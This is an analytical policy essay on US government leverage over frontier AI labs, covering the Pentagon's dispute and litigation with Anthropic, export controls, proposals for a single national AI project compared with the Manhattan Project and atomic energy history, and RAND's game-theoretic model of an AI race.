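Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic with far greater losses than its Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least twenty times as much. Many large companies do some defence work, and they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military.

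### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and courts have reached opposite results on them. The first, which Congress passed in 2010 out of worry about foreign tampering with military computers, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or maliciously subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

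Judge Lin suspended the measures under her jurisdiction in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 definition and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

The Pentagon's evidence was thin. Its case rested on a four-page memo from Michael, in which he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he no longer made this claim and instead discussed the risk from new versions of the model. He had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent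 with suspecting the company of sabotage.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of managing military purchasing from a courtroom during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

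Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to reach a model on a classified network, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. This argument is weak because it applies to every company that trains AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Lin had used the same description to support the opposite view, noting that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

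The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. That plausibly explains removing Claude from military systems, since a customer may reasonably drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. It does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes boots for the army should have to. For those wider measures, Lin's finding that the government was punishing Anthropic fits the evidence better.

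Under the rulings, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those contractors use, but it cannot stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

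### What the designation does to other suppliers

Hegseth demanded Claude without the two bans and never got it. He did get a way to exclude Anthropic, which may influence other companies more than it influences Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In her view, the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, and a supplier that openly states its limits commits neither.

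In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic's claim is somewhat exaggerated, since the secretary can use this law only to control what enters government systems. A lab that sold nothing to the government or its contractors could ignore the law.

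The Pentagon's supporters answer that soldiers need to know their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to switch suppliers but a weaker reason to apply the supply-chain label, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without the label and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

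### Replacing Claude

The change was still slow. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That period ended at the start of September, but on 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work off them. A Korean news story, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it.

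How well the replacements work is less certain. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, wrote in late October that the military was relying more on OpenAI but might not have found an adequate substitute. They also describe it as struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, though the reports they cite for this date from March. Although seven months is fast for military procurement, it is a long time to keep using a product from a company that Michael's memo had called an unacceptable threat.

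Meanwhile, other officials were trying to get more of Anthropic's technology. Amodei met senior White House staff in April to discuss working together on Mythos, the company's strongest model, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest was under orders to remove its older ones.

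### What the other companies accepted

Anthropic's competitors made it easier for the Pentagon to refuse a compromise. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks for "lawful operational use": OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that develops open-weight models. Some reports count seven because Oracle was added after the first announcement. Several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so not all of them could replace Claude.

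"Lawful operational use" permits any use that American law does not forbid, and no federal statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. A company that accepts the phrase therefore relies on Congress, the courts and the Pentagon itself to set the limits.

Some companies did negotiate extra language. OpenAI said that its February agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But its published weapons clause applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". According to press reports in April, Google's agreement states that its models are not intended for either purpose without human oversight, but gives Google no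 veto over lawful operations. The Pentagon might be embarrassed if it ignored these clauses, but they leave the final decision with the government, an arrangement Anthropic had refused to accept.

Open-weight models may matter more in the long run than any contract clause. Once the Pentagon has a model's weights, it can train the model further itself, and the supplier cannot take the model back. The supplier's terms would still formally apply, but the Pentagon would no longer need the supplier for every new version. The D.C. Circuit majority based much of its reasoning on that need.

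### From buying models to influencing their release

A contract covers only what the military does with a model, but in June the government began to influence whether anyone else could use one. Trump's order of 2 June set up voluntary early government access to models, and developers still choose when to release them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. But the firm warns clients that voluntary measures like these could turn into purchasing standards and contract conditions. If that happened, a lab would have to give up government business to refuse early access.

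The restriction on Fable 5 came ten days after the order and did not depend on it. The government used export controls, which the Commerce Department administers under a 2018 law. These rules normally stop goods and technology from leaving the country, but showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce can also impose a control by writing to a single company, without first publishing a general rule.

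Because Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality, export controls made it stop serving Americans too. Officials would have needed another power to make a lab that could check stop serving Americans. Export controls are therefore most powerful against a product that anyone can sign up for.

The Cairo Review describes the Fable 5 decision as improvised by intelligence agencies, White House officials, the lab and the cloud provider that had raised the alarm. It expects the confusion to lead to demands for a more formal review process. The White House has since taken a modest step in that direction, announcing an executive order and an accord on "super intelligence" with the industry on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with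 AI companies instead of regulating them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed the accord, which is voluntary. They committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. As they stand, the commitments give the Pentagon no say over what a lab builds.

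Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its members include Emil Michael, a Pentagon official. In an interview reported in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department administers export controls on commercial technology, so Michael was threatening the labs with another department's power. After June, the labs had good reason to take him seriously. Losing foreign sales could cost a lab with customers all over the world more than losing every military contract.

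In early December the NSA sought to influence AI research as well as the release of models. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced restrictions on access to the findings but no pause.

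The NSA had an obvious defensive reason to ask, since a method for breaking common codes would endanger banks and government networks. The agency's job also includes breaking foreign codes, and it would prefer that other countries not learn the same methods. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive mattered more.

### Who decides what

These episodes involve several parts of the government, and only some of them are military.

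| Decision | Who made it | Why a company would comply |
|---|---|---|
| How the military may use a model | Pentagon | To keep its contracts and avoid a supply-chain designation |
| Which models count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA, after consulting civilian officials | Early access is voluntary, though officials may expect it |
| When Fable 5 could return | Commerce | Export controls are legally binding |
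| What the September accord asks for | White House and the companies | The commitments are voluntary |
| Whether to request a pause in cryptography research | NSA | A request, with no announced penalty |

The Pentagon has clear authority over the models on its own networks. To influence anything else, it has to persuade civilian departments or borrow their powers, and the proposals now in Congress would strengthen those departments. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals, none of which is law. Each would create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the labs and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

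If one of these bills passed, the government would have much more control over the labs, but most of the new power would be civilian. The NSA would probably still influence decisions, because it has classified knowledge and technical staff that a new regulator would lack.

### Military control or military dependence

The Pentagon has largely won control over what AI is used for within its own systems. Its suppliers have accepted that the government decides which lawful uses to pursue, and the one company that objected no longer supplies it. The Pentagon has much less control over who else may use a model, although the NSA helps choose which models the government examines before release.

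The evidence of military control is weakest for developers' decisions about what to build. Vincent reported that the Pentagon had started to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, so it clearly has some effect on the products it buys. But a company can adapt a general model for the military without letting the military decide what the next one will be. The cryptography request comes closest to military direction of a lab's research, and the labs' public reply did not promise to comply with it.

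Toh and Mullins have almost the opposite worry, arguing that the Pentagon depends so heavily on a few technology companies that it cannot properly control or oversee the tools it fights with. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, for example, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. In the Second World War, government planners set prices and allocated scarce materials. From the 1970s, the government handed more and more of this work to contractors and lost the staff who knew how to do it. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild some of that expertise, starting with the data that military AI learns from.

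Their account usefully corrects the idea that generals now run the labs. Rules about lawful use mean little if no one in the Pentagon can tell why a model recommended a target. But the Pentagon can still punish a supplier it depends on, even if it knows too little to supervise the replacement. That dependence is one reason officials reacted so strongly when Anthropic set conditions, since they had already built Claude into systems they were using in combat.

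The balance of power also depends on how many suppliers there are. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, which was broadly true. With several comparable models on the market, the Pentagon could lose access to one and keep fighting. A lab whose model had no equal would be in a much stronger position, at least until the government decided it could not tolerate that.

### What could lead the government to take ownership

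The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards tighter control and eventually nationalisation. One is a model with abilities that nearly everyone recognises as dangerous, which arguably exists already, because Anthropic itself judged Mythos too risky for general release. The government responded with voluntary testing and an eighteen-day restriction on a related model. Dangerous abilities alone do not seem to be enough to prompt nationalisation while the labs cooperate and officials think they can manage the risk.

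The government might also nationalise a lab if it discovered a major advance too late. The June order depends on labs telling officials what they have, so a lab that hid a breakthrough would discredit the arrangement. Even then, Congress might prefer to put inspectors in the lab, as the SAFE AI Act would, before it paid hundreds of billions of dollars for the company.

Military dependence is more dangerous when a supplier refuses to cooperate. Suppose only one lab had a model that could protect military networks from a new kind of cyberattack, and it banned a use the Pentagon considered vital. Designating the lab a supply-chain risk would then hurt the Pentagon more than the lab. Officials would have to accept the lab's terms, try to compel it under the Defense Production Act, or ask Congress for the power to take it over. A staff revolt, a cloud company's refusal to host military work, or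 bankruptcy could create the same problem without any decision by the lab's managers.

The last is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival had used frontier models to gain a military advantage. This would do the most to remove the legal obstacles, because a frightened Congress might quickly pass the law needed for a takeover. But it would not make ownership more useful, and emergency contracts might be an easier way for officials to get the staff and computers they wanted.

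The courts could also affect which of these paths the government takes. If the full D.C. Circuit overturns the designation of Anthropic, the Pentagon will lose an easy way to threaten suppliers that set conditions. It could then negotiate more patiently and keep several suppliers for every important task. It could also rely more on export controls, or ask Congress for the power to compel labs, which current law does not clearly provide.

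## How a single government AI project would work and who would command it

In the strongest form of control, one state project takes over the country's most advanced AI work, and the competing labs either join it or stop training frontier models. Government ownership alone would not create a single project, since a government could buy both OpenAI and Anthropic and let them go on competing. People who propose such a project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project. After the 2024 election, for example, the think tank SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* called for "moonshot" programmes on that model to speed up work on AGI.

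The Manhattan Project started slowly. As Aschenbrenner recalls in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for about $6,000 of research money, and American officials ignored a British report on the bomb for much of 1941. The Army took charge in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command, but companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 people in 1944. Some nine-tenths of the money went on factories and bomb material, and only a small part on designing the weapon.

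### The scale of a national project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's prices. Because the American economy was much smaller then, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) measures the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as shares of GDP instead. Private companies now spend far more than either programme did. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, 2026).

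| Programme | Cost |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost in today's prices | about $30 billion |
| Manhattan Project, peak year (0.4% of GDP) at today's GDP | $122 billion |
| Apollo programme, peak year (0.8% of GDP) at today's GDP | $244 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, planned for 2026 | about $740 billion |

The four companies plan to spend about six times what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, even after adjusting for the size of the economy, and nearly nine-tenths of the Pentagon's regular annual budget. Some of the money will go on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but data centres account for most of the recent growth in their spending.

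Berg and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated how large a training run a national project could attempt. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on costs other than hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing power every year. If the chips then ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. A separate estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, put the project's hardware at the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, and its training run at about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, and around 500 times the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025.

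The four companies now plan to spend three times this estimate's budget in 2026 alone, so a government that matched Apollo would not be adding an extraordinary amount of money. It could add more by pooling the country's existing AI compute. Berg and Ho calculate that this would give one project four or five times as much compute as the largest private developer has, and would bring the growth in training runs forward by about a year.

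They also give reasons the project might fall short. Engineers normally test their methods on a series of smaller training runs before a very large one, and more money does little to shorten that work. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might lead the government to start a national project but also cut off the chips the project needed.

### Chips, power, people and secrets

The government might be able to get the chips without buying any company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act could let officials give one AI contractor priority for chips and data centres, and then control how the rest are distributed. If the contractor got enough chips, no other lab could assemble a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, though the other labs would still belong to their shareholders and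 could keep selling their existing models.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the legality of this is contested, especially without support from Congress or the courts. The president would have to make the findings about scarcity that the Act requires, and the excluded labs would sue. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so if the project took most of them, chatbots would become slower or unavailable for hundreds of millions of people.

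A monopoly on chips would also weaken with time, so the project could delay its competitors but not shut them out for good. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI ability. Barnett and Scher warn that, if this trend continues, more and more of the world's existing hardware will be enough for dangerous work. A comment under the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AI's dependence on huge clusters to uranium enrichment, the difficult and visible step in making a bomb. The comparison is imperfect because physics sets a minimum for how much uranium a bomb needs, while the compute requirement keeps falling.

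Electricity might be harder to get than Berg and Ho suggest. They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7, and think the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that power companies had planned for 2027 could be enough. Their figure appears to assume that the chips draw only 40 per cent of their full power. Chips in a large training run usually draw much more, so the project might need about twice as much electricity, more than all those new plants could supply. Berg and Ho also suggest that the government could requisition nearby power stations under the Defense Production Act. The Act no longer allows that, but priority orders for turbines and electricity could have some of the same effect.

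The project would need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project did. Aschenbrenner imagines a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site. Federal salaries could not match what the labs pay, so the government would probably have to employ the researchers through contractors. The researchers would also need vetting. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, think the government's own clearance process is too slow and recommend private background checks.

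Engineers cannot simply merge OpenAI's best model with Anthropic's, so the project would probably build on one lab's model or train a new one. It could gain more from combining the labs' data and research methods, which they now hide from each other, than from their existing weights. Barnett and Scher list several ways to bring the labs in, including payment, extra compute, legal orders and help with security. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), though a lab that could not get chips anywhere else would have little choice.

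The government could keep the project's methods secret but not its existence. Every expert Harris and Harris asked said that foreign governments would notice its energy use. The experts also advised against disguising it by spreading one cluster over several states, because the cables between the sites would be too easy to attack.

### Three designs for the project

Under Aschenbrenner's design, the labs, the big cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, which would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The design assumes that superintelligence is only a few years away and will decide wars, and that no start-up can protect it from Chinese spies. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials, but he doesn't say which of them would decide what, and he complains that hardly anyone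 has worked on the question. The companies would be closer to the finished product than nuclear weapons contractors are. Those firms make parts for American weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. Most of his technical forecasts had come true or were on course by May 2026, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, but the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The political forecast could still come true, but Aschenbrenner was too confident in calling the project inevitable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives an economic reason why several labs might survive. Even if training becomes enormously expensive, two developers can both make money as long as the revenue from AGI is more than twice the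 cost of building it.

Harris and Harris, of the security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They assume that China has penetrated all the leading American labs and that the race to superintelligence has begun. They would put the Department of Energy in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure projects and nuclear security. But most of the specialists, including some government officials, doubted that the government could manage such a fast-moving project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose a public-private partnership in which the department supervises and people from the labs build the AI.

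The government and private investors would also split the costs. Investors would pay for making the models more capable and earn a return on any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the AI, which investors have less reason to fund. Harris and Harris noted that the big cloud companies' expected spending for 2025, about $300 billion, was close to a fifth of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. The companies' plans for 2026 come to more than two-fifths by the same measure, so the government now has even more reason to want private money.

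Harris and Harris borrow their chain of command from nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve each major decision independently, and officers would be authorised in advance to make a few urgent ones. They acknowledge that a nuclear crew has very few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using an AI can ask it for almost anything. The project might therefore need a way to check instructions before its most dangerous models receive them. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command would support the Department of Energy, a civilian department that also builds the country's nuclear weapons, and the project would include intelligence operations against rivals from the start. The armed forces could have a great deal of influence without being formally in charge.

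Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has centralised AI, without taking a position on whether it should, and asks how to make the project less dangerous. One proposal is a board of civilian experts on AI risk, whose powers Congress would write into law. The project could train a larger model, or use a new one for its own research, only if the board approved by a large majority. Each time, the technical staff would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe.

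Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. The board would normally decide whether to start again, but it would have no say over how the government used a finished model against a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse admits this boundary is blurry. If the board believed China was about to overtake the project, it might accept a risk it would otherwise refuse.

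The president might be able to dismiss and replace board members who voted no, rather than override the board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the members in much the same way as those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson, without citing a cause.

### How civilians took over the atomic bomb

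Americans have already argued at length over whether soldiers or civilians should control such an important new technology. When the Second World War ended, the Army was running the atomic programme under wartime authority and wanted a permanent law. It helped draft the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The bill would have created a part-time commission that was nominally civilian but could include serving officers.

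Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill. According to EBSCO's history of the bill, they had resented Groves's wartime security rules and thought research depended on the free exchange of ideas. Opponents in Congress moved the hearings to a new Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who introduced a competing bill that December.

McMahon originally wanted to exclude the military from the new commission. Groves then persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. The House voted to put a military representative on the commission itself but gave way in the final negotiations, Time reported. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The following January, five full-time civilian commissioners took over the Army's atomic plants, laboratories and staff, along with a government monopoly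 on the technology.

The military kept considerable influence. An officer headed the commission's weapons division. If the Military Liaison Committee thought a decision would harm national defence, it could take its objection to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either of them could appeal to the president. The president also decided each year how many bombs the commission could make, and could order it to give weapons to the armed forces.

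This history shows that a decisive weapon does not have to belong to the military, but civilian control did little to limit the weapons programme. Under the civilian commission, the US stockpile grew from roughly a dozen atomic bombs in 1947 to more than a thousand by 1953. Truman began handing complete bombs to the Air Force in 1951, and within about a decade the military held most of the stockpile. The scientists did not get the openness they wanted either, because the Act kept nuclear research secret and allowed the death penalty for the worst disclosures. A civilian AI project could be as secretive and as focused on weapons as a military one.

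The settlement also came a year after the Army had built the bomb and used it on two cities, and Congress had months of peace in which to debate it. An AI project might make its most important decisions in its first year or two, so a law passed afterwards would be much less useful. Harris and Harris want the chain of command in place before the project needs it, for a similar reason.

Civilians could not take over AI in quite the same way. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic industry, which had no customers, so Congress only had to decide which part of the state should run it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stated that nobody could yet determine how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. The reference article *Atomic Energy Acts* explains that by the early 1950s President Eisenhower wanted American industry to develop nuclear power, and a new law in 1954 made this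 possible. With AI, the civilian industry came first, so a state monopoly would have to take away something people already use.

The military and civilian uses of AI are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. The commission could run the laboratories while the bombs were kept in a guarded store, and everyone knew who controlled access to them. A model that helps design medicines could also be used to plan cyberattacks, and it could be copied to a military network within hours. A civilian agency would have to control who used the model and for what, which would be much harder than guarding bombs.

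### Would one project be safer than several labs?

Better security is probably the strongest argument for a single project. The government has counter-intelligence staff and classified facilities that no company can match, and it would have fewer sites to protect. Harris and Harris report that several teams have studied whether they could secure an existing data centre against the best foreign spies and provisionally concluded that they could not. They want a new one in a remote area, and one such site would be easier to build than five.

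Forethought replies that the government could also protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves. Foreign spies would try much harder to get into a single project that held all of America's best AI. One site would also be a single point of failure, whereas if one of several independent labs were attacked, the others could carry on. Former special forces soldiers told Harris and Harris that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months.

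A single project would also have no American competitor to beat, so it could be more careful. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer is overtaking it. One project could set a single standard for everybody. Barnett and Scher add that the government would find it easier to slow AI down if there were fewer developers.

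But officials would probably have created the project to beat China, which would make it hard to pause when the evidence looked worrying. Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt to frontier AI, worry most about losing control of AI, and they rate that danger as high both with a national project and with today's lightly regulated labs. They think a national project would reduce misuse by terrorists and criminals but make war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely.

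It is hard to predict how a merger would affect the speed of development. A merged project would start with several times the compute of any one lab, but bureaucracy could waste much of that advantage. Competition also lets companies test different ideas at the same time. The project could preserve some of this variety by running several teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it made uranium and plutonium by different methods at once. Its managers would still have to choose which teams to fund, without customers to tell them which model worked better.

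Losing staff could slow the project even more. Some researchers would refuse to build weapons or to work under constant surveillance, and others would fail the vetting. Harris and Harris see the many Chinese nationals at American labs as a serious security risk. But the Manhattan Project relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, and Fermi was legally an enemy alien when he joined the work. A project that excluded everyone with foreign ties might be more secure but would lose many of its best people.

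Automation could eventually make these departures matter less. Harris and Harris expect AI agents to take over most AI research, and a former OpenAI researcher's objections would have little effect on a project that could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher. Concentrated power would then be much more dangerous, because the people in charge would no longer need many others to cooperate.

Aschenbrenner worries that a lab's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and trusts the constitution, the courts and the army's traditions more than any company's board. This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one private company, but a less convincing one for giving it to one government project. Aschenbrenner lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the existing safeguards, but an AI system would refuse such an order only if its developers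 had trained it to. Harris and Harris fear that a political appointee serving for four years could end up with more power than any leader in history.

Forethought tentatively concludes that this danger makes a single project a bad idea overall, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Several labs can watch each other and have the expertise to notice if one has secretly trained its AI to serve a particular person. They also have to sell their best models to stay in business, which spreads the benefits. A single project could promise to sell its best models too, but its leaders could break the promise without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought suggests a more limited version, in which the government does only the most expensive part of training and the safety tests. Private companies would then adapt and sell slightly less advanced models. This would preserve some competition,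 but only the state would have the most powerful model.

Outsiders would also find it harder to check the project's work. Today they can learn something about the labs from published research, lawsuits and former employees, but classification would cut off much of that. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special inspector general with technical staff, and a formal way for employees to dispute safety decisions anonymously through a representative. Harris and Harris want the overseers to talk directly to researchers, because they heard repeatedly that some labs filter what the government learns. These measures could give a few cleared officials a better view than they have now, but everyone else would still see less.

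Congress tried a similar arrangement with atomic energy. A joint committee had access to the secrets and became one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. Even so, by the 1960s a growing number of critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was too lax about radiation and reactor safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. An AI project that judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict of interest, and secrecy would make it harder for critics to find out whether it was too lax.

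## Why a rival state might or might not copy a US takeover

If the US government took over its leading AI labs, rival governments would soon hear about it. They might see tighter security and American models withdrawn from sale abroad, but they would have to decide whether to take over their own labs without being sure what the US meant to do with its project. No state has faced quite this choice before, so the best guides are theories about how states respond to each other's weapons.

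### How one state's safety can threaten another

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. The political scientist Jervis (1978) gives the British navy as an example in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Other governments had reason to worry about it even if Britain meant them no harm.

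Jervis compares two games. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a rabbit. They all like a share of the stag best, so a hunter leaves only if he thinks somebody else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A state in a Stag Hunt arms only out of fear, while a state in a Prisoner's Dilemma also hopes to gain something.

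Officials can misjudge a rivalry by overlooking the possibility that neither side will act. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and favoured building. As Jervis notes, it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one. A government that considered only an American AI project, a Chinese one or both would make the same mistake.

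The security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are closely intertwined and often work in the same way. A foreign government would learn little about US intentions by studying an American model, so it would probably pay more attention to who controlled the model.

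Jervis observes that governments worry more about a rival's new transport links when the links have no commercial value, because only a military purpose can explain them. Similarly, a company that sells chatbots has an obvious commercial reason to build a huge data centre. If the Pentagon took over the company and closed the chatbot, foreign officials would no longer have a commercial explanation for the data centre.

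A state's response also depends on how badly it would suffer if it waited. Jervis argues that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, rather than act at the first ambiguous sign of danger. A nuclear-armed rival may be in this position. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, and a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might not wait.

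### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the think tank RAND, presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get a payoff of A. The other gets a payoff of B from adopting the technology later.

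If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops to x, which is less than a half. When either accelerates, both incur a shared penalty, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or losing control of the AGI.

If neither accelerates, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB, minus the shared cost. Accelerating alone therefore pays only if

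(0.5 − x)(A − B) > shared cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 16. The table shows what one country can expect if the shared cost is below or above 16.

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
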